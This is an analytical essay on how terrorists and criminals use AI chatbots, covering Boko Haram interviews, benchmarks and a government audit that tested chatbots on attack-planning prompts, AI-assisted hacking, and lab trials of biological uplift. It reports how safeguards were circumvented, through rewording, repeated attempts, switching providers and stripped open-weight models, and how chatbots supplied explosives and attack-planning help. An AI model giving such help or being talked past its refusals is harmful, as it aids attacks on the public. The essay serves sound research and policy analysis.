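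In July 2026 the University of Cambridge published a study by Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, of how the movement uses AI. Its title, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, quotes a former commander. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes the 57 face-to-face interviews she held with 27 former members, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists, in northeast Nigeria in summer 2025 and early 2026. Although she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, she says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to open up took a lot of trust-building.

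Interviewees in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) said outsiders brought AI to the camps. They said operatives linked to Islamic State taught selected ISWAP commanders to use chatbots from about 2023. A former commander described dozens of members sitting around a big screen at one session, where he remembered seeing OpenAI's logo for the first time. The trainers supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and kept helping online afterwards. JAS got its training through other jihadist contacts.

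Both factions then set up AI teams of between five and 20 people. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed questions to a commander or the AI team, which put them to a model and sent back advice. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a podcast discussion, Juelich explains that the leaders rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers with phones or the internet either. Counting holders by their accounts would therefore miss most of the people the models helped, since a few subscriptions could serve a whole faction.

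The former members said they used six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) before, during and after attacks. Fighters who captured an unfamiliar weapon once had to wait for an answer from Islamic State's network or for a visiting trainer. With a chatbot, commanders could identify the weapon and learn to maintain it the same day. Several said AI had helped make their bombs more powerful. One fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that 20 men could sometimes be enough.

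In the most widely reported example, ISWAP members used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases. Attackers had been dying in the trenches, and the members had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram, who once led the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, adds in *The Handler Was the App* that the group then captured the base.

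In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich says that a developer could hardly be expected to block a question about jumping a motorcycle, but that safeguards should have stopped the questions about explosives. They sometimes did, and former members described refusals and suspended accounts. But the former members considered these manageable, because trained members could often get past a refusal or take the question to another company's model. Chan warned of this "safety arbitrage".

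Some former members of Boko Haram said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Its leaders apparently disagreed more about releasing biological weapons than about acquiring them. The group has not obtained any such weapon, and its known uses of AI are all conventional.

### What the interviews can prove

The interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram adopted AI, but much weaker evidence of how much AI helped it. Juelich had no chat logs to check them against. The interviewees were recalling events at least a year old, and people who have left an armed group may exaggerate its abilities or play down their own part. The 27 interviewees were also not a random sample, because all of them had survived, left and agreed to talk. But members of two rival factions told similar stories, and Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported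 what his own research had begun to uncover.

It is harder to know what the group would have done without AI. While learning to use chatbots, it was also searching the internet, receiving foreign instructors and gaining experience in battle. If its bombs became more powerful, the reason may be advice from a model or from a visiting bomb-maker. Juelich does not measure how much AI helped or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The closest thing to such a claim comes from former ISWAP members, who told her that they had long tried to turn drones into weapons, with help from the internet and from foreigners, and that AI finally gave them the specific answers they needed.

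Former members also complained that AI gave them false answers, and some of their comrades died experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the advice was wrong or the men carried it out badly. "Trial and error can kill you," one commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." But ISWAP had eighteen deaths for eight successful jumps, which suggests a good deal of trial and error, though it may have thought the base was worth those deaths.

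The interviews cover 2023 and 2024, though one former member could also describe events in 2025. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since then. Their models have also improved. The study may therefore overstate how often a current chatbot would answer such a team and understate how useful its answers would be.

At least in ISWAP's case, AI changed which accomplices the group needed more than it reduced their number. ISWAP came to depend less on distant weapons experts, which left governments fewer of them to deter with threats. But it gained new helpers who paid for subscriptions, delivered laptops and taught classes, and some of them travelled to do it. Former members thought the group's main limitation was a shortage of people who were good at using AI.

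### Other groups and lone attackers

Islamic State shares technical skills across its provinces, so Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached its other affiliates. But groups differ a great deal. Tricia Bacon of American University, who had recently been in Mogadishu, told Byman and colleagues that al-Shabaab in Somalia seemed to lag behind Boko Haram in using AI. American air strikes have made al-Shabaab wary of using phones and the internet. It is also already training its members to use drones, which it learned about from the Houthis in Yemen, and a mature organisation has trouble absorbing two technologies at once.

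In Mogadishu, the government has gained more from AI than al-Shabaab has. It has installed cameras that track vehicles and drivers, which has made it much harder for the group to use car bombs. Bacon worries that the government will also use the cameras to watch its political opponents. A government that uses AI to defend a city against terrorists may still misuse it in other ways.

People acting alone or in small cells have also used chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has documented more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence. According to Ingram, these cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaida used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly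 explosion in Delhi in November 2025. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Those deaths show that killers used AI, but not that AI caused the deaths. A gunman could usually have found the same information elsewhere. Other users failed despite the help. In January 2025, an American soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself inside it before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with Claude's help.

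Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. We would expect some rise even if the tools didn't make plotters more dangerous, because as people do more of their research with chatbots, so will the few who are planning attacks.

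### How chatbots respond to a terrorist's questions

Tests can show what current models will tell a would-be attacker, which interviews about 2024 cannot. On July 1, 2026, Tech Against Terrorism launched a benchmark at the United Nations that measures this. Its researchers sent about 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist cases, to 27 models and judged whether each answer would have given a terrorist something useful that a search engine would not.

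According to DW, 32% of the answers did. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they expressed reluctance but supplied the material anyway. Ingram reports that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Small changes in wording that kept the technical content the same raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

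Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, were the safest, and two model versions from the French company Mistral were among the least safe. So among models nobody had tampered with, the developer's care mattered more than whether the weights were public. Open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% of the requests in one test and 100% in another.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article about these results, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help, from its safeguards, which determine how much of that help it will give. A single score can hide this difference. A weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that answers one request in fifty. The testers call a useful answer "uplift", but they judged the text, not what people could do with it.

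The July figures probably understate what a determined attacker could get, because the testers sent single prompts and did not follow up after a refusal. They also used only English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist use they had identified.

In October the organisation published results for more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. Some prompts began with the user saying they were a terrorist who meant to cause mass harm.

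This standard is very strict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers only 1% of dangerous questions and that the test contains 100 of them. The chance that it answers at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A model that nearly always refuses would then probably fail, so the October result doesn't mean that models answered three in five requests. It also can't be compared with the July figure to see whether safeguards are getting better or worse. The strictness is still reasonable for a group like ISWAP, which had accounts with several companies and time to keep asking, because such a group needs only one complete answer from one capable model.

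### What a "viable plan" shows

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four of the most popular chatbots in spring 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Unlike the benchmark's testers, GAO's investigators kept going after a refusal. They randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four produced feasible information for an attack, including targets, timing and methods, in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past all of them with widely known techniques.

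GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. It concluded that the chatbots had assembled existing information into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

| Test | Size | Main result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 models, about 2,500 prompts | About a third of answers more useful than a web search | Repeated attempts, other languages, most kinds of terrorist use |
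| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | More than 130 models, hundreds of requests | Three in five models failed | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| GAO, spring 2026 | Four chatbots, one run each | Feasible attack information from all four | How often this would happen, and whether a novice could carry out the plan |

The GAO result is strong evidence that safeguards on the leading services could be beaten in early 2026. One failure would be enough to show this, and the safeguards failed in all four cases. The result is weak evidence of how often safeguards fail, because the investigators ran each test only once. They also had no second team plan the same attacks with a search engine, so the comparison with "weeks or months" is an estimate.

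An expert's approval of a plan is limited evidence that an attacker could carry it out. The bomb squad commander could tell good instructions from bad ones, but novices often can't, and in Nigeria that may have been fatal. The test also didn't require anyone to buy materials without arousing suspicion, build anything, keep accomplices quiet or go through with an attack.

An invented example shows how much a good plan might matter. Suppose an attack has five steps (planning, getting materials, building the device, staying hidden and carrying out the attack) and an amateur has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a chatbot makes only the planning certain to succeed, that chance doubles to about 6%, but most attempts would still fail.

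Speed could matter more than quality, because fewer people give up when the work is quicker, as Righetti estimated for biological attacks. If saving weeks of research doubled the number of amateurs who went ahead, and their chance of success also doubled, successful attacks would quadruple. GAO's tests can't show whether either has happened. Police might also catch more of these amateurs, since someone who uses a hosted service to plan an attack leaves a record with the developer.

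### The case for expecting gradual change

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will transform terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that groups will mostly use commercial models and other widely available tools, taking opportunities as AI becomes part of everyday software. It expects the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and cites a warning that claims about terrorists and AI often rest more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use.

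One reason for this view is that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, reliable weapons. A group whose attack fails loses people and money and looks weak. In 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice with a rented lorry, which required no technical advice. Another reason, which Ingram takes from CSIS, is that amateurs often fail because of stress, carelessness, lack of money or having nobody they can trust, and a chatbot does little to solve these problems.

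Even people who campaign against terrorist use of AI share some of this caution. According to ADF Magazine, Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, told the Guardian that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities". Bacon expects AI to improve some activities of some groups by 5% or 10%, and perhaps 20%.

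The interviews from Nigeria support much of this. Boko Haram used ordinary commercial chatbots to get more out of motorcycles, captured guns and homemade bombs. A subscription is also the kind of cheap tool that groups are thought to prefer, though false answers make it less reliable than they would like. But the interviews contradict the belief that terrorists would be slow to adopt AI and would use it mainly for propaganda. Juelich suggests that researchers got this wrong partly because propaganda was the use they could see.

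Gradual gains from AI can still do harm. Boko Haram's war has killed roughly 2,500 people a year. If the movement were responsible for all those deaths and AI made it 10% deadlier, another 250 people would die each year. The real figure would be lower, because the army and other armed groups caused some of the deaths, but it could still exceed the toll of most attacks that make headlines in Europe or America.

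Small gains can also add up to something new for a particular group. Armed drones were familiar on battlefields long before ISWAP had them, but a Nigerian soldier might still see the group's success with them as revolutionary. Juelich argues that what matters is whether a group can do something it could not do before, and that analysts who wait for a capability no one has ever had are setting the bar too high. Bacon acknowledges that her evidence comes mostly from established organisations with their own ways of working. A new group that built its methods around AI from the start might progress faster, though there is no good example yet.

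### Criminals and the break-ins of autumn 2026

Criminals have had more reason than terrorists to adopt AI early, because it is good at the computer work many criminals already do for a living. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

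By mid-2026 a criminal had also used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This was the only confirmed case as of June, according to testimony published that month by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Finding such flaws used to take rare skill, and criminals often bought the results from specialists.

Reported attacks rose sharply in the autumn. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In Japan, organisations sent the privacy regulator 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring there had been fewer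 than 200 a month, so the daily rate had grown more than sevenfold. On December 5, Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) described campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

These figures don't separate criminals from other attackers. The autumn's known campaigns include those of Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, which have links to China, and criminals can use the same free tools as these groups. The Japanese count also includes every breach of that type, with or without AI, though investigators suspect AI was involved in many. Part of the increase could come from a single flaw in widely used software, or from companies becoming more willing to report breaches. But reporting would have to change a great deal to produce a sevenfold rise in half a year, and the British agency saw an increase at the same time.

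According to the British agency, attackers paired automated hacking software with cheap open models, or bought illicitly resold access to other models. A developer's identity checks don't catch either kind of user. The rise followed a summer in which ARTEX and several capable open-weight models became available. That timing fits the agency's account but doesn't prove that these tools caused the rise.

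The attacks themselves were not new. The agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports the case for building resilience rather than restricting models. But small organisations that have never had good security practice can no longer rely on attackers being too busy to target them.

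There is much less evidence about damage. A count of breaches doesn't measure how much the attackers stole, how many victims paid or how long services were down, and a warning that attackers are targeting infrastructure doesn't mean that they have disabled it. One would also expect criminals who need their victims to stay in business to steal data and demand money rather than shut them down. So far, the harm from AI-assisted crime has grown mainly because there are more attacks.

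### Adoption, uplift and scale

These cases are better evidence about adoption than about uplift or scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the interviewees said Islamic State was teaching ISWAP commanders to use such tools at some point in 2023. At least one terrorist network therefore began organised training little more than a year after the technology's public release. It looks unsafe for governments to assume that a well-connected group will need several more years after Toner's adaptation buffer ends to learn to use what has become available. That assumption may be more reasonable for a group under constant air attack, like al-Shabaab.

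Claims about whether AI has contributed to a group's successes are largely guesses, because the evidence needed to measure uplift is divided. AI companies have the chat logs, intelligence agencies have intercepted messages and recovered bombs, and researchers have interviews. Someone with all three could check whether a faction's bombs changed after it asked AI about them, and whether they changed more than those of a group without AI. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Rebecca Hersman has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would share such information, and Juelich supports the idea.

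AI has probably already multiplied the number of criminal cyberattacks, since one person can run many at once and copying a method takes almost no effort. Terrorists can't multiply bombings in this way, because each one needs its own materials and people willing to take the risk. None of the cases from Nigeria or elsewhere shows AI enabling terrorists to kill more people in a single attack than they already had with guns, vehicles and conventional explosives.

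## Whether AI could let a small group kill on a mass scale

Chemical and biological weapons could let a small group kill far more people in one attack than conventional weapons do. Aum Shinrikyo tried harder to use them than any other known non-state group, and Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a government. But its biological weapons killed nobody, and whether AI could change that outcome for a similar group depends on why the sect failed.

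### Why Aum Shinrikyo did not kill more people

By the mid-1990s Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and claimed tens of thousands more in Russia. US Senate investigators reported that its assets exceeded $1 billion, although that figure may be too high. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied virology in graduate school. The chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry.

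The sect opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after failing to win influence through elections. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the sect released botulinum toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt. Scientists who later examined samples concluded that the sect had been growing a strain used in vaccines. Bleek finds that these failures did not deter Aum.

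It had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway the following March. The sarin used in Tokyo was impure and the attackers released it crudely, so a better-prepared attack would probably have killed many more.

One explanation for this record is that Aum lacked hands-on skill. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks biology was harder for the sect than chemistry because growing bacteria takes a feel that comes only from practice, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the sect's difficulties using interviews with members, some of whom were on death row, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

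Secrecy is another explanation, because Aum's scientists could not ask anyone outside the sect for help when they were stuck. The need for secrecy also led the sect to destroy most of its sarin after a newspaper reported on January 1, 1995, that police had found traces of the chemical near its compound. In March, expecting a police raid, it made a new batch in a hurry.

The third explanation is bad management. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, gave people jobs as much for their devotion as for their ability, and subordinates had reason to hide failures from him. Telling him in 1991 that the toxin did not work might have saved the programme years, but it would have been personally risky. The group also moved from one weapon to another before mastering any.

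These causes are hard to separate because each made the others worse and there are few other cases to compare. But AI does not affect them all in the same way.

AI could help most with mistakes that came from ignorance. A group that describes its results to a capable model may learn within minutes that something is wrong, whereas Aum went on for years without realizing it. AI also makes secrecy less of an obstacle, since members can ask for advice without telling another person, although a hosted service keeps a record of what they ask.

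AI would have a harder time fixing bad management, because a leader who punishes bad news can ignore a chatbot as easily as a scientist. But a smaller group might need less management. If a model could stand in for several specialists, three people who trusted each other might attempt what Aum divided among dozens. AI would not give them the money or the extra people for physical work that a larger group has.

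### The argument over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but find hard to write down, such as recognizing by sight that a cell culture is unhealthy. Many scholars doubt that information alone, from a book or an AI model, is enough to produce a biological weapon, mainly because the work also requires tacit knowledge.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the fullest version of this argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compared state programmes with Aum's and found that success depended on people working together for years, under managers who let them share what they learned. Even with written instructions and experienced staff, Soviet scientists needed several years to make an established process work at a new plant. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) makes a related point about published science. Vogel talked to the American researchers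 who built a poliovirus from its genetic sequence in 2002 and found that the work relied on skills that newcomers had learned by working beside people who already had them, although many people had taken the result to mean that anyone could do it.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but they think someone could cause serious harm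 without it.

The evidence that basic laboratory skills are common is strong. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering living things. Most of these people had teachers, though, and none of them were trying to hide their work. The figures are therefore better evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work than that an isolated group could learn it in secret.

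AI matters to this dispute because it can answer questions while the work is going on. When a beginner's attempt fails, a model can suggest a cause from a photograph of the result, which a printed protocol cannot do. The Center for a New American Security, whose warning Kempkey and colleagues cite, thinks this kind of help could speed up non-state groups' efforts to get biological agents. Models may also be acquiring some of the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues say takes years to develop. In December 2025 OpenAI described an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient, though skilled scientists carried out the work.

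Robots could reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine molecular biology task, and the robot succeeded in all three attempts. The model's first instructions often contained errors, which it corrected after seeing the error message. The experiment took place in a working laboratory that already had the robot and supplies, which a small group would have to obtain without attracting attention.

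How much tacit knowledge protects the public also depends on the weapon. Sarin and anthrax don't spread from person to person, so an attacker who wanted to kill thousands of people with them would have to make a lot and deliver it well, which Aum failed to do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mainly from programmes that faced the same problem. It is less reassuring about a contagious disease, which spreads by itself, although an attacker would still have to produce it in a dangerous form.

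### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Until 2026, both sides argued mostly from history and written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then reported the largest experiment so far with real laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

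For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, working on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received training only in safety and the use of AI, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

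Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached nearly every intermediate step the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped modestly, but the data are also compatible with AI having slightly reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

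The experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect when so few people finished. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only about one person in seventeen did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, an experiment of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance.

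Other limits of the study made the participants' work easier in some ways, and harder in others, than a terrorist group's would be. The participants did not have to find premises, buy materials discreetly or join the tasks into a single project, as a terrorist group would. But they had only eight weeks of half-days and were forbidden to study at home, whereas Aum kept going for five years.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks and found that lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before doing anything by hand. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had chosen correctly according to the original analysis. Only 12 finished the task, so practical skill looked like the obstacle. But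 the notebooks showed that 31 of the 60 had used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 who had both right, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who got past the bad advice, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may have been the most able. Still, a repeat of the experiment with newer models could well find a larger effect.

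Nobody has published such a repeat on the same scale. These experiments are slow and expensive. This one cost about $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and employs one of the experiment's senior researchers. As a result, the best evidence about novices in laboratories by December 2026 came from models well over a year old.

### Why written tests give a different answer

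Models looked far more dangerous in written tests the same year. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the Boston participants could use, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about experiments in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people did with AI, but only on tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten participants with no scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks.

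That multiple is measured from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the trial, gives the scores as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Novices with AI did much better but still got most of the hard questions wrong, and each mistake can spoil a long experiment.

AI developers mostly run their own trials on paper too. They ask people to write a plan and have experts grade it, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. Anthropic has tested both novices and people with doctorates in biology, and reported larger gains than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, compares how novices did with a version of its Beam model and with Kimi K3. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total, so the result depends more on that person than on the models. Reflection has begun laboratory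 trials for more capable models.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Internet only | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without; combined estimate 1.4 times (0.74–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, published February 2026 | 57 novices | Internet only | Questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
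| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Internet only | Written plan | 1.97 times the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Internet only | Written plan | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without; no plan fully workable |
| Reflection, Beam, November 2026 | A small number of novices | Kimi K3 | Written plan | Too few people for a reliable comparison |

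Part of the disagreement comes from who writes the questions. Specialists word test questions precisely and include the facts that matter, but a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts those are. The beginner also can't tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas an expert would notice the mistake and ask again. In Boston, people with AI lost confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

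Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. People in the AI group also did not use everything the models offered, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so asking more questions was not enough. Practice at asking good questions might have helped, and people will get more of that practice as they use AI for other things.

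None of these reasons is permanent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models cope much better with vague or poorly written questions, which is the help a novice needs. *ABC-Bench* found the gap reversed, with model-written instructions succeeding more often on the real robot than in a simulation. In the laboratory, the researchers kept showing the model its errors until none were left, while in the simulation it often failed to check its own work.

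The participants also differ from the people who have tried to make such weapons. Aum had a virologist and a chemist, and a small group with one trained member could ask precise questions and catch many errors. Trained people start closer to success than novices, so they may need much less help, but the table includes no laboratory trial with them.

Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not raise the danger by the same amount, because an attacker must also want to act, get materials, avoid the police and cause an outbreak. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They linked that finding to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In Righetti's model, where AI also helps with planning, the rise is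 about sevenfold. These are estimates, but both suggest that a fivefold effect in the laboratory, about twice the upper end of the range for mid-2025 models, would be a serious concern.

### Safety thresholds that depend on the user

Before anyone can settle these questions, AI developers have to decide how to protect their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that names dangerous levels of capability and the protections required at each. All three define their biological thresholds partly by the kind of user a model could help, so the frameworks include judgements about who is dangerous.

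| Framework | Help for less skilled or poorer users | What follows | Help for experts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A novice with basic relevant training could make a known biological or chemical threat (High) | Strong safeguards before release, and protection of the weights | An expert could develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or the model could do the engineering itself (Critical) | Safeguards during development as well |
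| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | People with, for example, a science degree could make and use a known type of weapon | Filters against misuse and stronger protection of the weights | A team with experts and moderate resources could make a new weapon far more destructive than past catastrophes | An account of the risk in published reports, and stronger measures recommended for the whole industry |
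| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Groups with low to medium resources could do severe harm | A review of the safeguards before release, and protection of the weights | No separate biological level | – |

The lower thresholds are about how many people could carry out an attack. Far more people have a science degree than have run a weapons laboratory, so a model that enabled science graduates to make a weapon would add many possible attackers at once. The higher thresholds are about damage, because a model that helped one of the few expert teams make something new could lead to a disaster that no novice could cause.

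In 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold referred to help for moderately resourced state programmes. The 2026 version refers to teams with experts, which could belong to a state or to a well-funded group. This change makes sense if the danger depends on what a team can do, regardless of its legal status. None of the thresholds is about the most capable states, because a filter on a commercial chatbot would hardly hinder them.

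Aum does not fit neatly into either column. Its trained scientists made it more capable than the novice in the lower thresholds, but it was trying to make known weapons, not the new ones in the higher thresholds. A model that could guide a novice all the way to a known weapon would presumably help such a group too. But a model could become useful to a group with two trained scientists well before it could guide a novice, so a developer that waited for evidence about novices would add its safeguards too late. Developers have partly dealt with this by acting early. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI describes its High rating for Astra as precautionary.

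The baseline a developer chooses for comparison also matters. OpenAI's framework measures how much a model helps compared with the tools people had in 2021, before chatbots were common. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to learn how much its release would add to what people could already download. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but each release in a series could pass such a test while the total danger grew. If each of ten successive models made a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, success would become about 2.6 times as likely overall.

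These frameworks are also promises that companies make about their own models. Anthropic's 2026 version no longer commits the company to stop training unilaterally if its protections fall behind, partly on the argument that less careful competitors would continue.

### Predicting the first major attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper tries to identify in advance whose decisions would be to blame for such an attack, by assuming it has already happened and working back to the causes. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but not conventional ones like Boko Haram's.

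The paper looks for specific mistakes at every stage, from a model's development to its distribution and use. It assigns responsibility to developers, distributors and the governments that regulate both. This usefully corrects accounts that blame only the attacker. If someone used a downloadable model to make a weapon, the developer would have chosen to release the model, another company might have hosted the file, and a government would have allowed both.

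The paper closes with two imagined scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen. It counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper, a computer scientist, explained part of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He expects the attack to involve a danger that developers and government institutes already test for, and to come from either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

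The bar for a major attack is much lower than the developers' higher thresholds for catastrophe. It comes from the definitions of critical incidents in some AI laws, so it has the advantage of matching what governments may have to investigate. But a single ransomware attack on a large company could meet it by doing $1 billion of damage without killing anyone. Criminals have got much further with hacking than any group has with biology, so the first event to meet the definition may well be an attack like this. Governments would learn very little from it about whether a small group could start an epidemic.

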